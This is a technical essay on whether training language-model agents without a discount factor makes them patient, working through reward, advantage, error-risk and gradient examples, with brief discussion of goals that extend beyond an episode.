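# Does training without discounting make an AI policy patient?

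## What would it mean for a trained policy to be patient?

A coding agent is a language model that can open files, edit them and run commands. Suppose it can fix a bug in two ways. The short way takes 5 steps: find the faulty line, change it, run the tests, stop. The long way takes 20, because the agent first reads half the repository and then reruns the tests after every small edit. Both end with the tests passing. The training software gives a reward of 1 for a working fix and 0 for anything else, with nothing extra for speed, so both ways earn the same reward. After training on thousands of such bugs, the agent will probably be better at fixing them. It is less clear whether it will also be patient, partly because "patient" could mean several things.

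### The parts of a training run

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a program or a person scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make behaviour like the high-scoring attempts more probable. The model acts as a *policy*, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action in a given situation. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the policy as the language model itself, the situation as the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, and the action as the next token (a word or a piece of one). For a coding agent, the situation also includes the output of its commands, and one step, such as running the tests, usually takes many tokens to write.

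A *trajectory* is one complete attempt, from the prompt to the end. An *episode* is the stretch of interaction over which training counts reward. In chess, the rules determine when the episode ends, but a language model usually ends its own by producing a special end-of-sequence token, unless it reaches a length limit first. The length of an attempt therefore depends partly on the policy, as Yang and colleagues point out, and training can unintentionally make attempts longer or shorter.

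The reward in the bug example is a *terminal reward*: it arrives once, at the end. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) models ordinary text generation in the same way, with a reward of zero for every token before the last. To compare attempts, training uses the *return*, which adds up the rewards in an episode after shrinking each one according to its delay. The *discount factor*, γ, sets how much they shrink. It is a number between 0 and 1, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ once more. With a single reward $R$ at the end of $T$ steps, the return from the start is

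$$G = \gamma^{T-1} R.$$

At γ = 0.99, the 5-step fix has a return of about 0.96 and the 20-step fix about 0.83. Without discounting (γ = 1), both have a return of exactly 1. Yang and colleagues find γ = 1 in nearly all frameworks for language-model training.

The algorithm turns rewards into adjustments through the *advantage*, a measure of how much better an attempt did than some baseline. One widely used method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), takes the baseline from the model's other attempts at the same prompt. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If the model tries to fix the bug eight times and succeeds four times, each success gets an advantage of +1 and each failure gets −1. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, whether or not that token helped, as *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented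 Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes in its account of GRPO for agents. The algorithm then makes the tokens in successful attempts more probable and the tokens in failed attempts less probable.

A 5-step success and a 20-step success both get +1. If all eight attempts succeed, every advantage is zero, and the group pushes the model in no direction at all, whatever mix of short and long fixes it contains. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) makes the general point that a group whose rewards are nearly all the same contributes almost nothing to the update. (How an implementation averages over tokens can still treat long and short attempts differently.)

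The model also brings a past with it. Reinforcement learning has traditionally begun from a random policy, but a language model enters it with many abilities already in place, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, stresses. The *base model* here means the model as it stands just before reinforcement learning, with the habits that pretraining on text and fine-tuning on examples gave it. Some of those habits concern length: how often to double-check, how much to explain, when to stop. Many training recipes also hold the policy close to this starting point by subtracting a penalty proportional to the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

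$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is an output, $\pi$ is the current policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, which in the simplest case is the base model. The divergence is zero when the two give every output the same probability, and it grows as the policy assigns more probability to outputs that the reference model rarely produces.

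### A number in a file and a pattern in behaviour

The *objective's time preference* is how much weight the quantity maximised in training gives to the same reward at different delays. For a discounted return, this depends only on the discount factor γ, which a person sets in the training configuration.

Researchers have mostly chosen the discount factor, γ, for practical reasons rather than from a view of how a model ought to value the future. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the usual convention, which is to use a fixed discount below 1 for tasks that run forever, where the sum of rewards could otherwise grow without limit, and no discount for tasks that end. Lambert argues that in training on human preferences, the score applies to a whole response, so discounting would mark down some tokens relative to others for no principled reason. He adds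 that discounting may matter again for agents, whose steps are separate decisions. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) set γ below 1 because long chains of reasoning cost money and take time.

The code can include a discount factor γ that is not part of the objective. *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* defines a discounted return for individual steps but states its overall objective as the plain expected reward.

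The *effective time preference* is the trade-off between sooner and later outcomes shown in the trained policy's behaviour. To illustrate how this differs from the objective's time preference, we can change the reward in the bug example to the share of tests that pass. A quick patch at step 5 passes 6 out of 10 tests, for a reward of 0.6, and ends the episode. A proper repair takes until step 20 and passes all ten, for a reward of 1. Under the objective, the patch's return is $0.6\,\gamma^{4}$ and the repair's is $\gamma^{19}$. These are equal when $\gamma^{15} = 0.6$, or γ ≈ 0.967. The repair has the higher return if γ is above that value, and the patch does if γ is below it. At γ = 1, the repair would have the higher return however long it took, provided it finished within the episode.

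Measuring a policy's patience requires repeatedly offering the agent a choice between a smaller, sooner payoff and a larger, later one and counting how often it picks each, because its patience can't be calculated from the discount factor γ. If the agent trained only on all-or-nothing rewards, it never faced this choice in training, so γ = 1 was never applied to it. Its behaviour when it first faces the choice must then come from something else, perhaps the base model's habits or what it learned about finishing tasks in general. Training is also imperfect, and a policy can fall well short of maximising its objective even on the tasks it practised.

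Psychologists face the same problem with people, who have no explicit γ. *The Use of Nonmonetary Outcomes in Health-Related Delay Discounting Research* describes their standard procedure. The experimenter offers 100 dollars now or 100 dollars in 30 days, and most people take the money now. The experimenter then lowers the immediate amount to 90 dollars, then 80, and so on, until the person chooses to wait. If the person takes 80 dollars now but waits when offered 70, the indifference point is 75 dollars, so the 30-day delay has cut the value of the money by a quarter. Repeating this at other delays gives a curve of value against delay.

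*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language models. It defines the value of an option as its reward times a weight that depends on its delay, $V = \lambda(t)\, r$, and treats λ as something to fit to a model's choices and then check for stability across contexts. The check matters because the preference it measured was unstable.

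The comparison is awkward partly because the two quantities involve different kinds of time. γ applies to steps or tokens that the policy actually has to produce, while a question about 100 dollars next month only describes a delay, and the model that answers it doesn't wait for anything. A model could therefore choose the larger, later reward in such questions and still be unwilling to take fifteen more steps to get a larger reward itself.

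### Three things people call patience

Suppose someone reports that a model trained without discounting has become patient. They might have any of three behaviours in mind.

The weakest is taking a long route when a short one would do as well. For example, the 20-step fix repairs the same bug for the same reward as the short fix, with four times the work. The agent gives up nothing by taking longer, so we learn very little about how it would treat a real trade-off. The long route is some evidence against a strong preference for early reward, because an agent with that preference would have taken the short fix if it knew about it. But habit, bad luck in the search for the faulty line, or ignorance of the shorter fix would also produce the same 20 steps.

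Giving up a sooner, smaller payoff for a later, larger one is different, and it is what people ordinarily mean by patience. Psychologists study impatience of this kind as *delay discounting*, the fall in a reward's subjective value as the wait for it grows. *Relative contributions of personality, psychosocial functioning, and executive cognition to individual differences* links steep discounting to a weaker tendency to wait for larger rewards. The agent that passes up the 0.6 patch for the full repair shows this kind of patience if it knew that both were available. An agent that never noticed the quick patch does not show it, and neither does one that works for 20 steps on a bug with no partial credit, since it has no smaller payoff to give up.

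A policy could also be patient in the sense of caring about what happens after the episode ends. For example, a coding agent might spend extra steps restructuring code to make next month's changes easier, even though the episode ends today and nobody will score next month's results. The discount factor γ doesn't directly affect this kind of patience, because it only weights rewards within the episode. Training ignores later outcomes at any value of γ.

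In *Two concepts of an "episode"*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains why such concern is still possible. For example, a model trained to collect as many gold coins as it can in ten minutes could learn the goal of getting coins within ten minutes, or of getting as many coins as possible over all time, and both goals might earn the same reward. Training exerts no direct pressure toward the longer-term goal, but it may not remove that goal either.

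Carlsmith also warns that "episode" can mean two different things. Engineers often use it for the natural unit they chose to reward, such as one game or one conversation. He mainly uses it for the span over which training directly pushes the model to care about consequences. He cites experiments by Krueger and colleagues (2020) with a simple agent that each day can either take 1 point for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent. With each day as a separate episode, agents trained with policy gradients, the family of methods that includes GRPO, learned to take the point. Agents trained with Q-learning, a different algorithm, sometimes learned to give, even though it was set to ignore later days. So supporting a claim that a policy cares about nothing beyond the episode requires examining the algorithm closely and specifying which meaning of "episode" is intended.

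An agent can show one of these three behaviours without the others. It might reread every file out of habit and still take the 0.6 patch as soon as it finds one. Another agent might hold out for the full repair every time but show no interest in next month. Evidence for one behaviour is therefore weak evidence for the others. Long transcripts are the easiest evidence to collect, but they bear mostly on the weakest of the three behaviours.

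### What makes it a disposition

Calling a policy patient attributes a *disposition* to it, as calling a glass fragile does. This is a broader claim than saying that it waited for more in a single case, even a clear one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) starts from the simple analysis that a thing has the disposition to do M in condition C if it would do M were C to hold. A glass can be fragile without ever breaking. Likewise, a policy could be patient without ever having faced a choice between less now and more later, and a policy that once finished a very long job might not be patient.

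The simple analysis has trouble with two kinds of cases that are useful here. Packing material around a fragile glass stops it from breaking when struck. Philosophers call the packing a *mask*, because the glass is still fragile but the packing keeps its fragility from showing. The opposite is a *mimicker*. In the standard example, a styrofoam dish isn't fragile, but it makes a distinctive sound when struck, and a man who hates styrofoam hears the sound and tears the dish apart. The dish breaks when struck, for reasons that have little to do with its make-up. Philosophers still argue over how to repair the analysis, and some deny that it needs repair.

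Many features of a coding agent's setup can mask patience or mimic it. A tight token limit or an instruction to be brief could mask patience by cutting off a policy that would otherwise have held out for the better result. Mimickers are at least as common. The test server might time out and force fifteen retries, the prompt might ask for extreme care, or the base model might have a habit of repeatedly announcing its plan. Any of these would produce a 20-step transcript from a policy with no general tendency to accept delay for a better outcome, so one long transcript is very weak evidence of patience. Testing the policy under deliberately changed conditions would provide better evidence. The tests could lengthen the wait, reduce the gain from waiting, change the wording, reverse the order of the options, or use a task unlike anything in training. If the policy keeps accepting delay when the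 gain is worth it, and stops when it isn't, calling it patient starts to be justified.

Research on people suggests that we shouldn't require a policy to be perfectly consistent before calling it patient. Psychologists distinguish a trait, which *Does temporal discounting explain unhealthy behavior?* defines as a stable and enduring general tendency, from a state, which varies over shorter periods. Human discounting seems to have elements of both, since a person's discount rate varies while their rank relative to other people stays roughly the same. Odum, Becker and colleagues (2020), in *Delay Discounting of Different Outcomes*, found that people discount other goods more steeply than money, but that those who discount money steeply also discount other goods steeply. *Hunger increases delay discounting of food and non-food rewards* cites studies in which people's discount rates stayed fairly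 consistent up to a year apart, and others in which context or arousal shifted them.

The same standard seems reasonable for a policy, which need not apply one fixed λ to bug fixes, research projects and hypothetical sums of money. If training without a discount made the policy patient, it should accept delay more readily across most of those tasks than both its own base model and a policy trained identically except with γ below 1. Comparing it with the base model shows what reinforcement learning changed, but only the comparison with the second policy can show whether the missing discount was responsible.

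## What does an undiscounted objective leave undecided?

Training adjusts a policy to raise its *expected return*, the return averaged over all the attempts the policy might make. We can write it $J_\gamma(\pi)$ for a policy π and a discount factor γ. In the bug example without discounting, an attempt's return is 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they don't, so the average is simply how often they pass:

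$$J_1(\pi) = 1 \cdot P_\pi(\text{success}) + 0 \cdot P_\pi(\text{failure}) = P_\pi(\text{success}).$$

Ayoub and colleagues define a model's accuracy as this quantity, which has no term for length. If a 5-step fix and a 20-step fix both always work, a policy has an expected return of 1 whether it always uses the first, always uses the second, or picks between them at random. Policies that differ in other ways can also tie. A policy that renames a variable and changes it back before fixing the bug has the same expected return, and two policies that solve different bugs tie if they solve the same share.

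Moonshot AI's *Kimi-Researcher* (2025) describes a case where this tie occurs in practice. The company trained a web-research agent, and two correct attempts of different lengths can earn the same final reward. To favour the shorter one, the company multiplies the reward credited to step $i$ of a $T$-step success by $\gamma^{T-i}$. If γ were 0.95, the first step of a 5-step success would get 0.81 of the final reward, and the first step of a 20-step success would get 0.38.

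Rewards for partial progress don't necessarily favor finishing sooner. In *ProCredit*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained agents on tasks such as moving a wake-up alarm and switching off the other alarms. Their software reran the acceptance checks after every turn and gave a reward based on the change in the share that passed, without discounting (γ = 1). The sum of these rewards over an attempt depends only on the share of checks passing at the start and at the end. An attempt that passes every check scores 1.5 (1 for success and 0.5 for progress) whether it takes four turns or fourteen.

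### A discount just below 1

The returns under γ = 1 and γ = 0.9999 are nearly equal, but Ayoub and colleagues show that the best policies can be quite different.

Let ε = 1 − γ, the amount by which the discount factor falls short of 1. A success at step τ has a return of $(1-\varepsilon)^{\tau-1}$, which for small ε is close to $1 - \varepsilon(\tau-1)$, so each step of delay costs about ε. Averaging over attempts gives

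$$J_\gamma(\pi) = p(\pi)\,\bigl[1 - \varepsilon\,(L(\pi)-1)\bigr] + R_\pi(\varepsilon), \qquad |R_\pi(\varepsilon)| \le \tfrac12 (H-1)(H-2)\,\varepsilon^2.$$

Here $p(\pi)$ is the policy's probability of success, $L(\pi)$ is the average length of its successful attempts, $H$ is the largest number of steps an episode allows, and $R_\pi$ is the error of the approximation. For a 20-step fix that always works, at γ = 0.99, the bracket is 1 − 0.01 × 19 = 0.81, while the exact value is 0.826. Failed attempts don't count toward $L(\pi)$, because a reward of 0 stays 0 at any delay, so their length affects neither the discounted objective nor the undiscounted one.

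This formula multiplies length by ε, so when ε is small enough, even a slight advantage in success outweighs any difference in length. Length then matters only between policies that succeed equally often. Ayoub and colleagues prove this for *Blackwell optimal* policies, which have the highest return for every γ close enough to 1. Each of these policies has the highest achievable success rate and, among policies with that rate, the shortest successful attempts on average.

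The proof is by contradiction. Suppose another policy succeeded more often than a Blackwell optimal one. For γ close enough to 1, its higher success rate would outweigh any penalty for length, so it would have the higher return. Now suppose the other policy succeeded equally often but faster. The success terms would cancel, and the length term would give the other policy the higher return. In both cases, the original policy would not be the best for every γ near 1, so it would not be Blackwell optimal.

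Blackwell optimal policies exist whenever the set of candidate policies is finite. In an episode of at most $H$ steps, the difference between two policies' returns is a polynomial in γ. Unless this polynomial is zero everywhere, it crosses zero only finitely many times, so the ranking of the two policies stays the same as γ rises from the last crossing below 1 towards 1.

A Blackwell optimal policy is also optimal at γ = 1, but a policy can be optimal at γ = 1 without being Blackwell optimal. If both fixes always work, the discounted return of the 5-step fix exceeds that of the 20-step fix by $\gamma^4 - \gamma^{19}$, which is 0.134 at γ = 0.99, 0.015 at γ = 0.999 and 0.0015 at γ = 0.9999. This difference is positive for every γ between 0 and 1, so only the 5-step fix is Blackwell optimal. At γ = 1 the difference is zero, and both fixes are optimal.

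All of this concerns the best policies in a given set, and training may not find them. Noise in a training run can easily hide a lead of 0.0015, although Ayoub and colleagues got shorter answers to maths problems in their experiments by setting γ below 1. How close γ must be to 1 also depends on what counts as a step. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* compares this to interest rates, which are larger per year than per month. If each step of the coding agent takes 200 tokens, γ = 0.99 per step is about 0.99995 per token, while γ = 1 stays the same in any unit.

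### When the longer route works more often

In the example so far, both fixes are equally likely to succeed. But reading more code and rerunning the tests might catch some mistakes, so suppose the 5-step fix succeeds 70% of the time and the 20-step fix 75%. Their expected returns are $0.70\,\gamma^4$ and $0.75\,\gamma^{19}$.

| γ | 5 steps, 70% success | 20 steps, 75% success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.672 | 0.620 |
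| 0.995 | 0.686 | 0.682 |
| 0.999 | 0.697 | 0.736 |
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.750 |

The two routes have equal returns when $\gamma^{15} = 0.70/0.75$, or γ ≈ 0.9954. The short route has the higher return below that value, and the long route does above it. Ma and colleagues call the effect of a γ below 1 a "length tax", since every added turn lowers the credit for earlier ones. At γ = 0.99, the long route would have to succeed 81% of the time to be worth taking. At γ = 1, any increase in the success rate is enough, however small and however many steps it takes. A policy that succeeds 70.1% of the time after 10,000 steps ranks above one that succeeds 70% of the time after 5, if the episode allows that many steps.

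This is also why Ayoub and colleagues' theorem requires γ to be close to 1. In one of their examples, two policies always succeed, in three or four steps, while a third stops after two steps but succeeds only with some probability. If γ is too low, the third policy has the highest return.

Within an episode, undiscounted training rewards waiting if the wait raises the chance of success. Unlike a pointless detour, such a wait trades an earlier chance at the reward for a better one.

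The training signal in favor of waiting can be weak, though. Suppose GRPO scores a large group of attempts, half short and half long, and 70% of the short ones and 75% of the long ones succeed, or 72.5% overall. Each success gets an advantage of about +0.62 and each failure about −1.62, regardless of length. The advantages average about +0.06 for long attempts and −0.06 for short ones. The five-point difference in success would reach two standard errors with about 640 attempts of each kind.

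### Risk at every step

Extra steps can also lower the chance of success. Suppose each step carries a 1% risk of a fatal error, such as deleting a file that the agent can't restore, and nothing else can go wrong. A 5-step route then succeeds with probability $0.99^5$, about 95%, and a 20-step route with probability $0.99^{20}$, about 82%. The expected return at γ = 1 is the probability of success, so the short route now has the higher value even without a discount. The ratio between the two values is the same as γ = 0.99 would produce if the steps were safe.

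A standard result equates discounting with a constant risk that the episode ends at each step. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) interprets γ as the probability that an episode continues for another step. With a constant hazard rate λ, the chance of surviving $t$ steps is $e^{-\lambda t}$, which equals $\gamma^t$ if $\gamma = e^{-\lambda}$. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) cautions that this match may fail when the chance of ending depends on the situation or on what the agent does.

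A coding agent's risk depends on what it does. If we spread the failures in the 70% and 75% example evenly over the steps, the risk of failure is about 7% per step on the short route and about 1.4% on the long one. The long route is more likely to succeed, despite having four times as many steps, because the checking makes each step much safer. The risk of error therefore counts against adding risky steps but can favour adding careful ones.

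Real errors are also less regular than the formula assumes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calculates that if each step is right 99% of the time, the chance of a flawless run falls below one half at 69 steps. It treats this only as a baseline, because agents can repair their mistakes. In its example, a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing. If the agent never repairs anything, the run's chance of survival eventually falls by 3% per step. If the agent had an even chance of repairing an outstanding error at each step, I calculate that the fall would be about 0.3% per step.

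*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that agents' accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long trajectories to 0.44 in the last third, and that agents rarely recovered after a first error. These errors act as an implicit discount that gets steeper as the attempt goes on. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, treats independent errors at a constant rate as a useful null model that the evidence hasn't confirmed. It finds that runs tend either to go well or to derail badly, and that researchers can't yet reliably predict which will happen.

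The implicit discount should fade as models improve, so the same undiscounted objective puts less pressure to be brief on a reliable agent than on an unreliable one. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses the same formula to show that small gains in accuracy per step greatly lengthen the tasks a model can complete. At 99% accuracy per step, the chance of success falls to one half after about 69 steps, and at 99.9% after about 690. At 99.9%, the 5-step fix and the 20-step fix would succeed almost equally often (99.5% and 98% of the time).

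The risk of error also makes a policy's effective time preference harder to infer. A policy that learned to finish early because every extra step put the result at risk would look impatient, even though delay itself was not penalized.

### A maze with no time limit

Now suppose that nothing can go wrong and the episode can last forever. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's reinforcement learning textbook, has an exercise in which a robot gets a reward of +1 for escaping a maze and nothing at any other time. The designer trains it to maximise the total reward without a discount, but after a while the robot is no better at escaping than at the start. The reader has to explain why.

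The likely answer is that the robot had the highest possible return from the start. In a finite maze without traps, a robot that moves at random will get out eventually with probability 1, so its expected return is 1, and no policy can beat that. Suppose the maze is a straight corridor and the robot starts at the closed end, 20 steps from the exit. Walking straight out takes 20 steps and wandering at random takes 400 on average, but both have a return of 1. The chapter mentions a common alternative, a reward of −1 for every step before the escape. The average return is then −20 for walking straight out and −400 for wandering, so the robot can raise its return by learning to escape faster.

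Unlike this robot, a coding agent can fail. While it fails often, the objective still separates better policies from worse ones, and how long the agent takes matters wherever it affects success. On bugs that the agent almost always fixes, the objective barely constrains how long the fix should take, much as in the maze.

Without discounting, an agent that can always finish later has no reason to finish now, so it may never finish. Suppose the robot's maze has a loop that passes the exit. The robot earns 1 whether it leaves now, after one more lap, or after a thousand. Taking one more lap never lowers the reward it can earn, but if it takes another lap every time it reaches the exit, it never leaves and earns 0.

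*Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* rules this out with an axiom it calls horizon continuity and describes as a mild version of impatience. The axiom requires that the value of following a plan for $n$ steps and then switching to some other policy approaches the value of following the plan forever as $n$ grows. The loop violates this axiom because circling for $n$ steps and then leaving has value 1 for every $n$, while circling forever has value 0.

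The same difficulty is well known in shortest-path problems, where an agent tries to reach a goal at the lowest total cost. *Convex duality for stochastic shortest path problems in known and unknown environments* (2022) describes cycles of zero-cost moves that a policy can repeat forever without reaching the goal. A common solution is to add a small cost to each step. In *Proper Policies in Infinite-State Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (2017), this stops policies that never reach the goal from counting as optimal, because even a tiny cost per step adds up to an infinite total over endless steps.

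The cost slightly distorts the original problem. *OPSRL-SSP* (2026), which raises every cost below some small ε to ε, shows that this adds at most ε times the average number of steps the best policy needs per episode. In the 70% and 75% example, a cost above about 0.0033 per step would make the short route better.

Discounting is a less reliable solution when an agent can return to the same state. In *Bridging the Gap between Total and Discounted Return Maximization in Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Wen and colleagues (2024) construct a loop in which one move gives a reward of −1 and the next gives γ. Each lap lowers the total reward by 1 − γ, so circling forever lowers it without limit, whereas leaving gives a total of −2. But the discounted return is −1 for circling and −1 − γ for leaving, so a discounted objective favors circling. This remains true however close γ is to 1, because the reward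 in the loop changes with γ. Yin and colleagues also derive a bound on how much total reward discounting can lose. One term in the bound is proportional to 1 − γ times the length of the longest possible trajectory, so moving γ toward 1 is guaranteed to eliminate that term only if trajectories have a maximum length.

Language-model training usually limits the length of an episode, as Ma and colleagues' setup does by limiting the number of turns. The expected return is then the probability of success before the limit, and an agent that circles until the limit gets 0. With a limit of 100 steps, the robot wandering in the corridor would escape in only about 9% of its runs, and training could raise that rate.

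A step limit doesn't reward finishing early. With a limit of 100, a certain success at step 20 earns the same return as a certain success at step 99, while a success at step 101 earns nothing. The limit lowers a long route's expected return only if the route might exceed it. For instance, if the 20-step fix occasionally takes 60 steps, a limit of 50 will lower its success rate, but a limit of 500 won't.

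Engineers sometimes use a token limit to make models' responses shorter. ThinkPrune, a method from Yang and colleagues, gives zero reward to any response over the limit and tightens the limit from one round of training to the next. If the limit is instead generous and fixed, all policies that reliably succeed within it score equally under the objective, and which one the model learns depends on the base model and the update rule.

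## How does the base model decide among equally successful behaviours?

Suppose a coding model fixes a certain bug quickly in 10% of its attempts before any reinforcement learning, using 200 tokens each time. It fixes the bug slowly in another 5%, using 800 tokens. The remaining 85% fail after 100 tokens. The average attempt uses 0.10 × 200 + 0.05 × 800 + 0.85 × 100 = 145 tokens.

We then train the model with a reward of 1 for a fix and 0 for a failure, without discounting. If training works, the failures disappear, and their 85% share has to go to the short fix, the long fix or both. The objective doesn't determine the split. The trained policy might keep the base model's proportions. Short fixes were twice as common as long ones, so it would use the short fix two thirds of the time and the long fix one third. The average attempt would then take 400 tokens, almost three times as many as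 before, although nothing rewarded length.

The average rose only because the failures were short. The base model's successful attempts already averaged 400 tokens. If its failures had taken 1,000 tokens instead of 100, the same training would have cut the average from 910 tokens to 400. A change in average length is therefore weak evidence that training altered the balance between short and long solutions.

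### The closest successful policy

Of the policies that always succeed, the one that keeps the base model's proportions of short and long fixes has the lowest KL divergence from the base model, at 1.90. The divergence is 1.96 for an even split, 2.30 for using only the short fix and 3.00 for using only the long one.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, prove this in general. Let $p$ be the base model's distribution over complete attempts, and let $S$ be the set of successful ones, so that $p(S)$ is 0.15 in the example. For any policy $q$ that always succeeds,

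$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(q \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid S)\bigr) - \log p(S).$$

Here $p(\cdot \mid S)$ is the base model's distribution with its failures removed and the rest rescaled to sum to 1. The last term is 1.90 for any $q$ we choose. The other term is zero only when $q$ equals $p(\cdot \mid S)$, which is therefore the policy closest to the base model.

Dymetman (2026) calls it the *filtered model* in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* and explains how a KL penalty leads to it. With a penalty of strength β, the best policy multiplies the base model's probability of every success by the same factor, $e^{1/\beta}$, and then rescales. The short and long fixes therefore keep their two-to-one ratio for any positive β, and the probability of failure approaches 0 as β does. At β = 0 there is no penalty, so all policies that always succeed tie again.

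### Policy gradient as two alternating projections

The more interesting claim in *RL's Razor* is that policy gradient finds the closest successful policy even without a KL penalty, because many training runs don't use one. The argument divides training into two-step rounds.

The filtering step samples attempts from the current policy $\pi_t$ and keeps the successful ones. The remaining attempts follow the distribution $q_t = \pi_t(\cdot \mid S)$. The result above shows that this is the always-successful distribution closest to $\pi_t$.

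In the fitting step, the model learns to imitate $q_t$ through ordinary supervised learning on its own successes. It may be unable to represent $q_t$ exactly, so it moves to the policy π with the smallest $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_t \,\|\, \pi)$ among those it can represent.

Policy gradient combines the two steps. With a reward $R$ of 0 or 1 and a success rate $J$, its update direction is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_t}\bigl[R(y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y)\bigr] = J \cdot \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q_t}\bigl[\nabla \log \pi(y)\bigr].$$

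Failures contribute nothing to the left-hand side, so it equals the gradient for imitating the successes, scaled by $J$. Subtracting a baseline from the reward, as GRPO does, reduces noise but leaves the expected direction unchanged.

If the model in our example could represent any distribution, one complete round would be enough. Filtering would give two thirds short and one third long, and fitting would reproduce those proportions. A model that can represent only some distributions needs more rounds. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the rounds converge to the always-successful policy closest to the base model among those the model can represent.

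The conditions are demanding. The set of possible policies must form an exponential family, a class of distributions with convenient geometry, and Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks generally don't satisfy this. Every policy in the family must also give every output some probability, yet the family must contain a policy that never fails. Taken literally, those two requirements conflict, so training can only approach the perfect policy.

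Finally, each fitting step must be exact, or its errors must add up to a finite total. Real training instead takes one small step towards the successes and then samples again. Whether many small steps produce the same policy as a few complete ones depends on the kind of step.

### Two gradients that choose differently

An ordinary gradient step measures distance by how much the model's parameters change, while a *natural* gradient step measures it by how much the policy's probabilities change. Both raise the success rate, but they can lead to different, equally successful policies.

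Müller and Cayci (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, analyse the natural gradient for problems with finitely many states and actions, where the policy has a separate probability for each action in each state. For a single choice, their rule changes the probability of option $a$ at the rate

$$\frac{d\pi_a}{dt} = \pi_a\,(R_a - J).$$

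The term in brackets is the option's advantage, which is $1 - J$ for every success. The probabilities of all successes therefore grow by the same percentage, so the ratio between any two never changes. The ratio of the short fix to the long fix, for example, stays at two to one throughout training.

Müller and Cayci prove the corresponding result for choices spread over many states. With infinitesimal steps, the natural gradient converges to the optimal policy closest to the starting one. Distance here is the sum of the KL divergences in each state, weighted by how often the policy visits that state. At time $t$, the policy is exactly the one that a KL penalty of strength $1/t$ would select, even though training applies no penalty.

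The theorem assumes a discount factor below 1, and under that assumption a 5-step fix and a 20-step fix wouldn't score equally. But if we treat a whole attempt as one action, there is no later action to discount, and the theorem covers our example.

The plain gradient behaves differently. Give each option $a$ an adjustable score $z_a$, and let the policy be a *softmax* of the scores, the formula that language models use to turn scores into probabilities:

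$$\pi_a = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_c e^{z_c}}, \qquad J = \sum_a \pi_a R_a.$$

Differentiating gives $\partial J/\partial z_a = \pi_a(R_a - J)$. If training follows this gradient exactly, the score of a successful option rises at the rate $\pi_a(1-J)$. For two successful options, $\log(\pi_a/\pi_b) = z_a - z_b$, so

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\pi_a}{\pi_b} = (\pi_a - \pi_b)(1 - J).$$

The right-hand side is positive whenever $a$ is the more likely option, so $a$'s lead grows until the success rate reaches 1, even though both options earn the same reward. Both rules contain the expression $\pi_a(R_a - J)$, but in the natural gradient it is the change in a probability, while in the plain gradient it is the change in a score, which is on a logarithmic scale.

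Applying both rules to the example, with just three possible outputs (the short fix, the long fix and the failure), gives the following paths.

| Success rate | Short to long, natural gradient | Average tokens | Short to long, plain gradient | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% (base model) | 2 to 1 | 145 | 2 to 1 | 145 |
| 50% | 2 to 1 | 250 | 3.2 to 1 | 222 |
| 90% | 2 to 1 | 370 | 7.2 to 1 | 256 |
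| 99% | 2 to 1 | 397 | 21.5 to 1 | 225 |
| approaching 100% | 2 to 1 | 400 | all short | 200 |

Under the plain gradient, the average attempt first gets longer as the short failures disappear, then gets shorter as the short fix replaces the long one. If the long fix had been more likely at the start, training would have ended with every attempt 800 tokens long. The plain gradient favours whichever solution starts out more likely, regardless of length.

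This also explains why the convergence theorem in *RL's Razor* doesn't apply to the plain gradient. The error left after each small fitting step is about the remaining failure rate, $1 - J$. Under the plain softmax gradient, that rate falls no faster than $1/t$, so the sum of the errors grows without limit.

### What counts as one choice

A language model generates each attempt token by token, using the same weights throughout, rather than having a separate adjustable score for each complete attempt. The softmax result therefore has different implications for a language model.

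The result concerns individual options, and "short fixes" may cover many different texts. Suppose the 10% consists of ten different short fixes at 1% each, while the 5% is a single long fix that the model always writes the same way. If each text has its own score, the long fix is the most likely option and gains on every short one. In a real network, an update that raises the probability of one short fix probably raises that of similar ones too, so the options that matter are something like families of similar solutions.

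It also matters where in the attempt the choice occurs. If the policy has separate scores for each step, the same algebra applies to a single step, with $1 - J$ replaced by the tied actions' shared advantage at that step multiplied by how often the policy reaches it. The likelier action's lead grows only if a worse action is also available at that step. For example, suppose the model begins every attempt by writing either "quick fix" or "careful fix", and both lead to success equally often. Neither has an advantage over the average, so the plain gradient leaves their ratio unchanged on average, as the natural gradient does.

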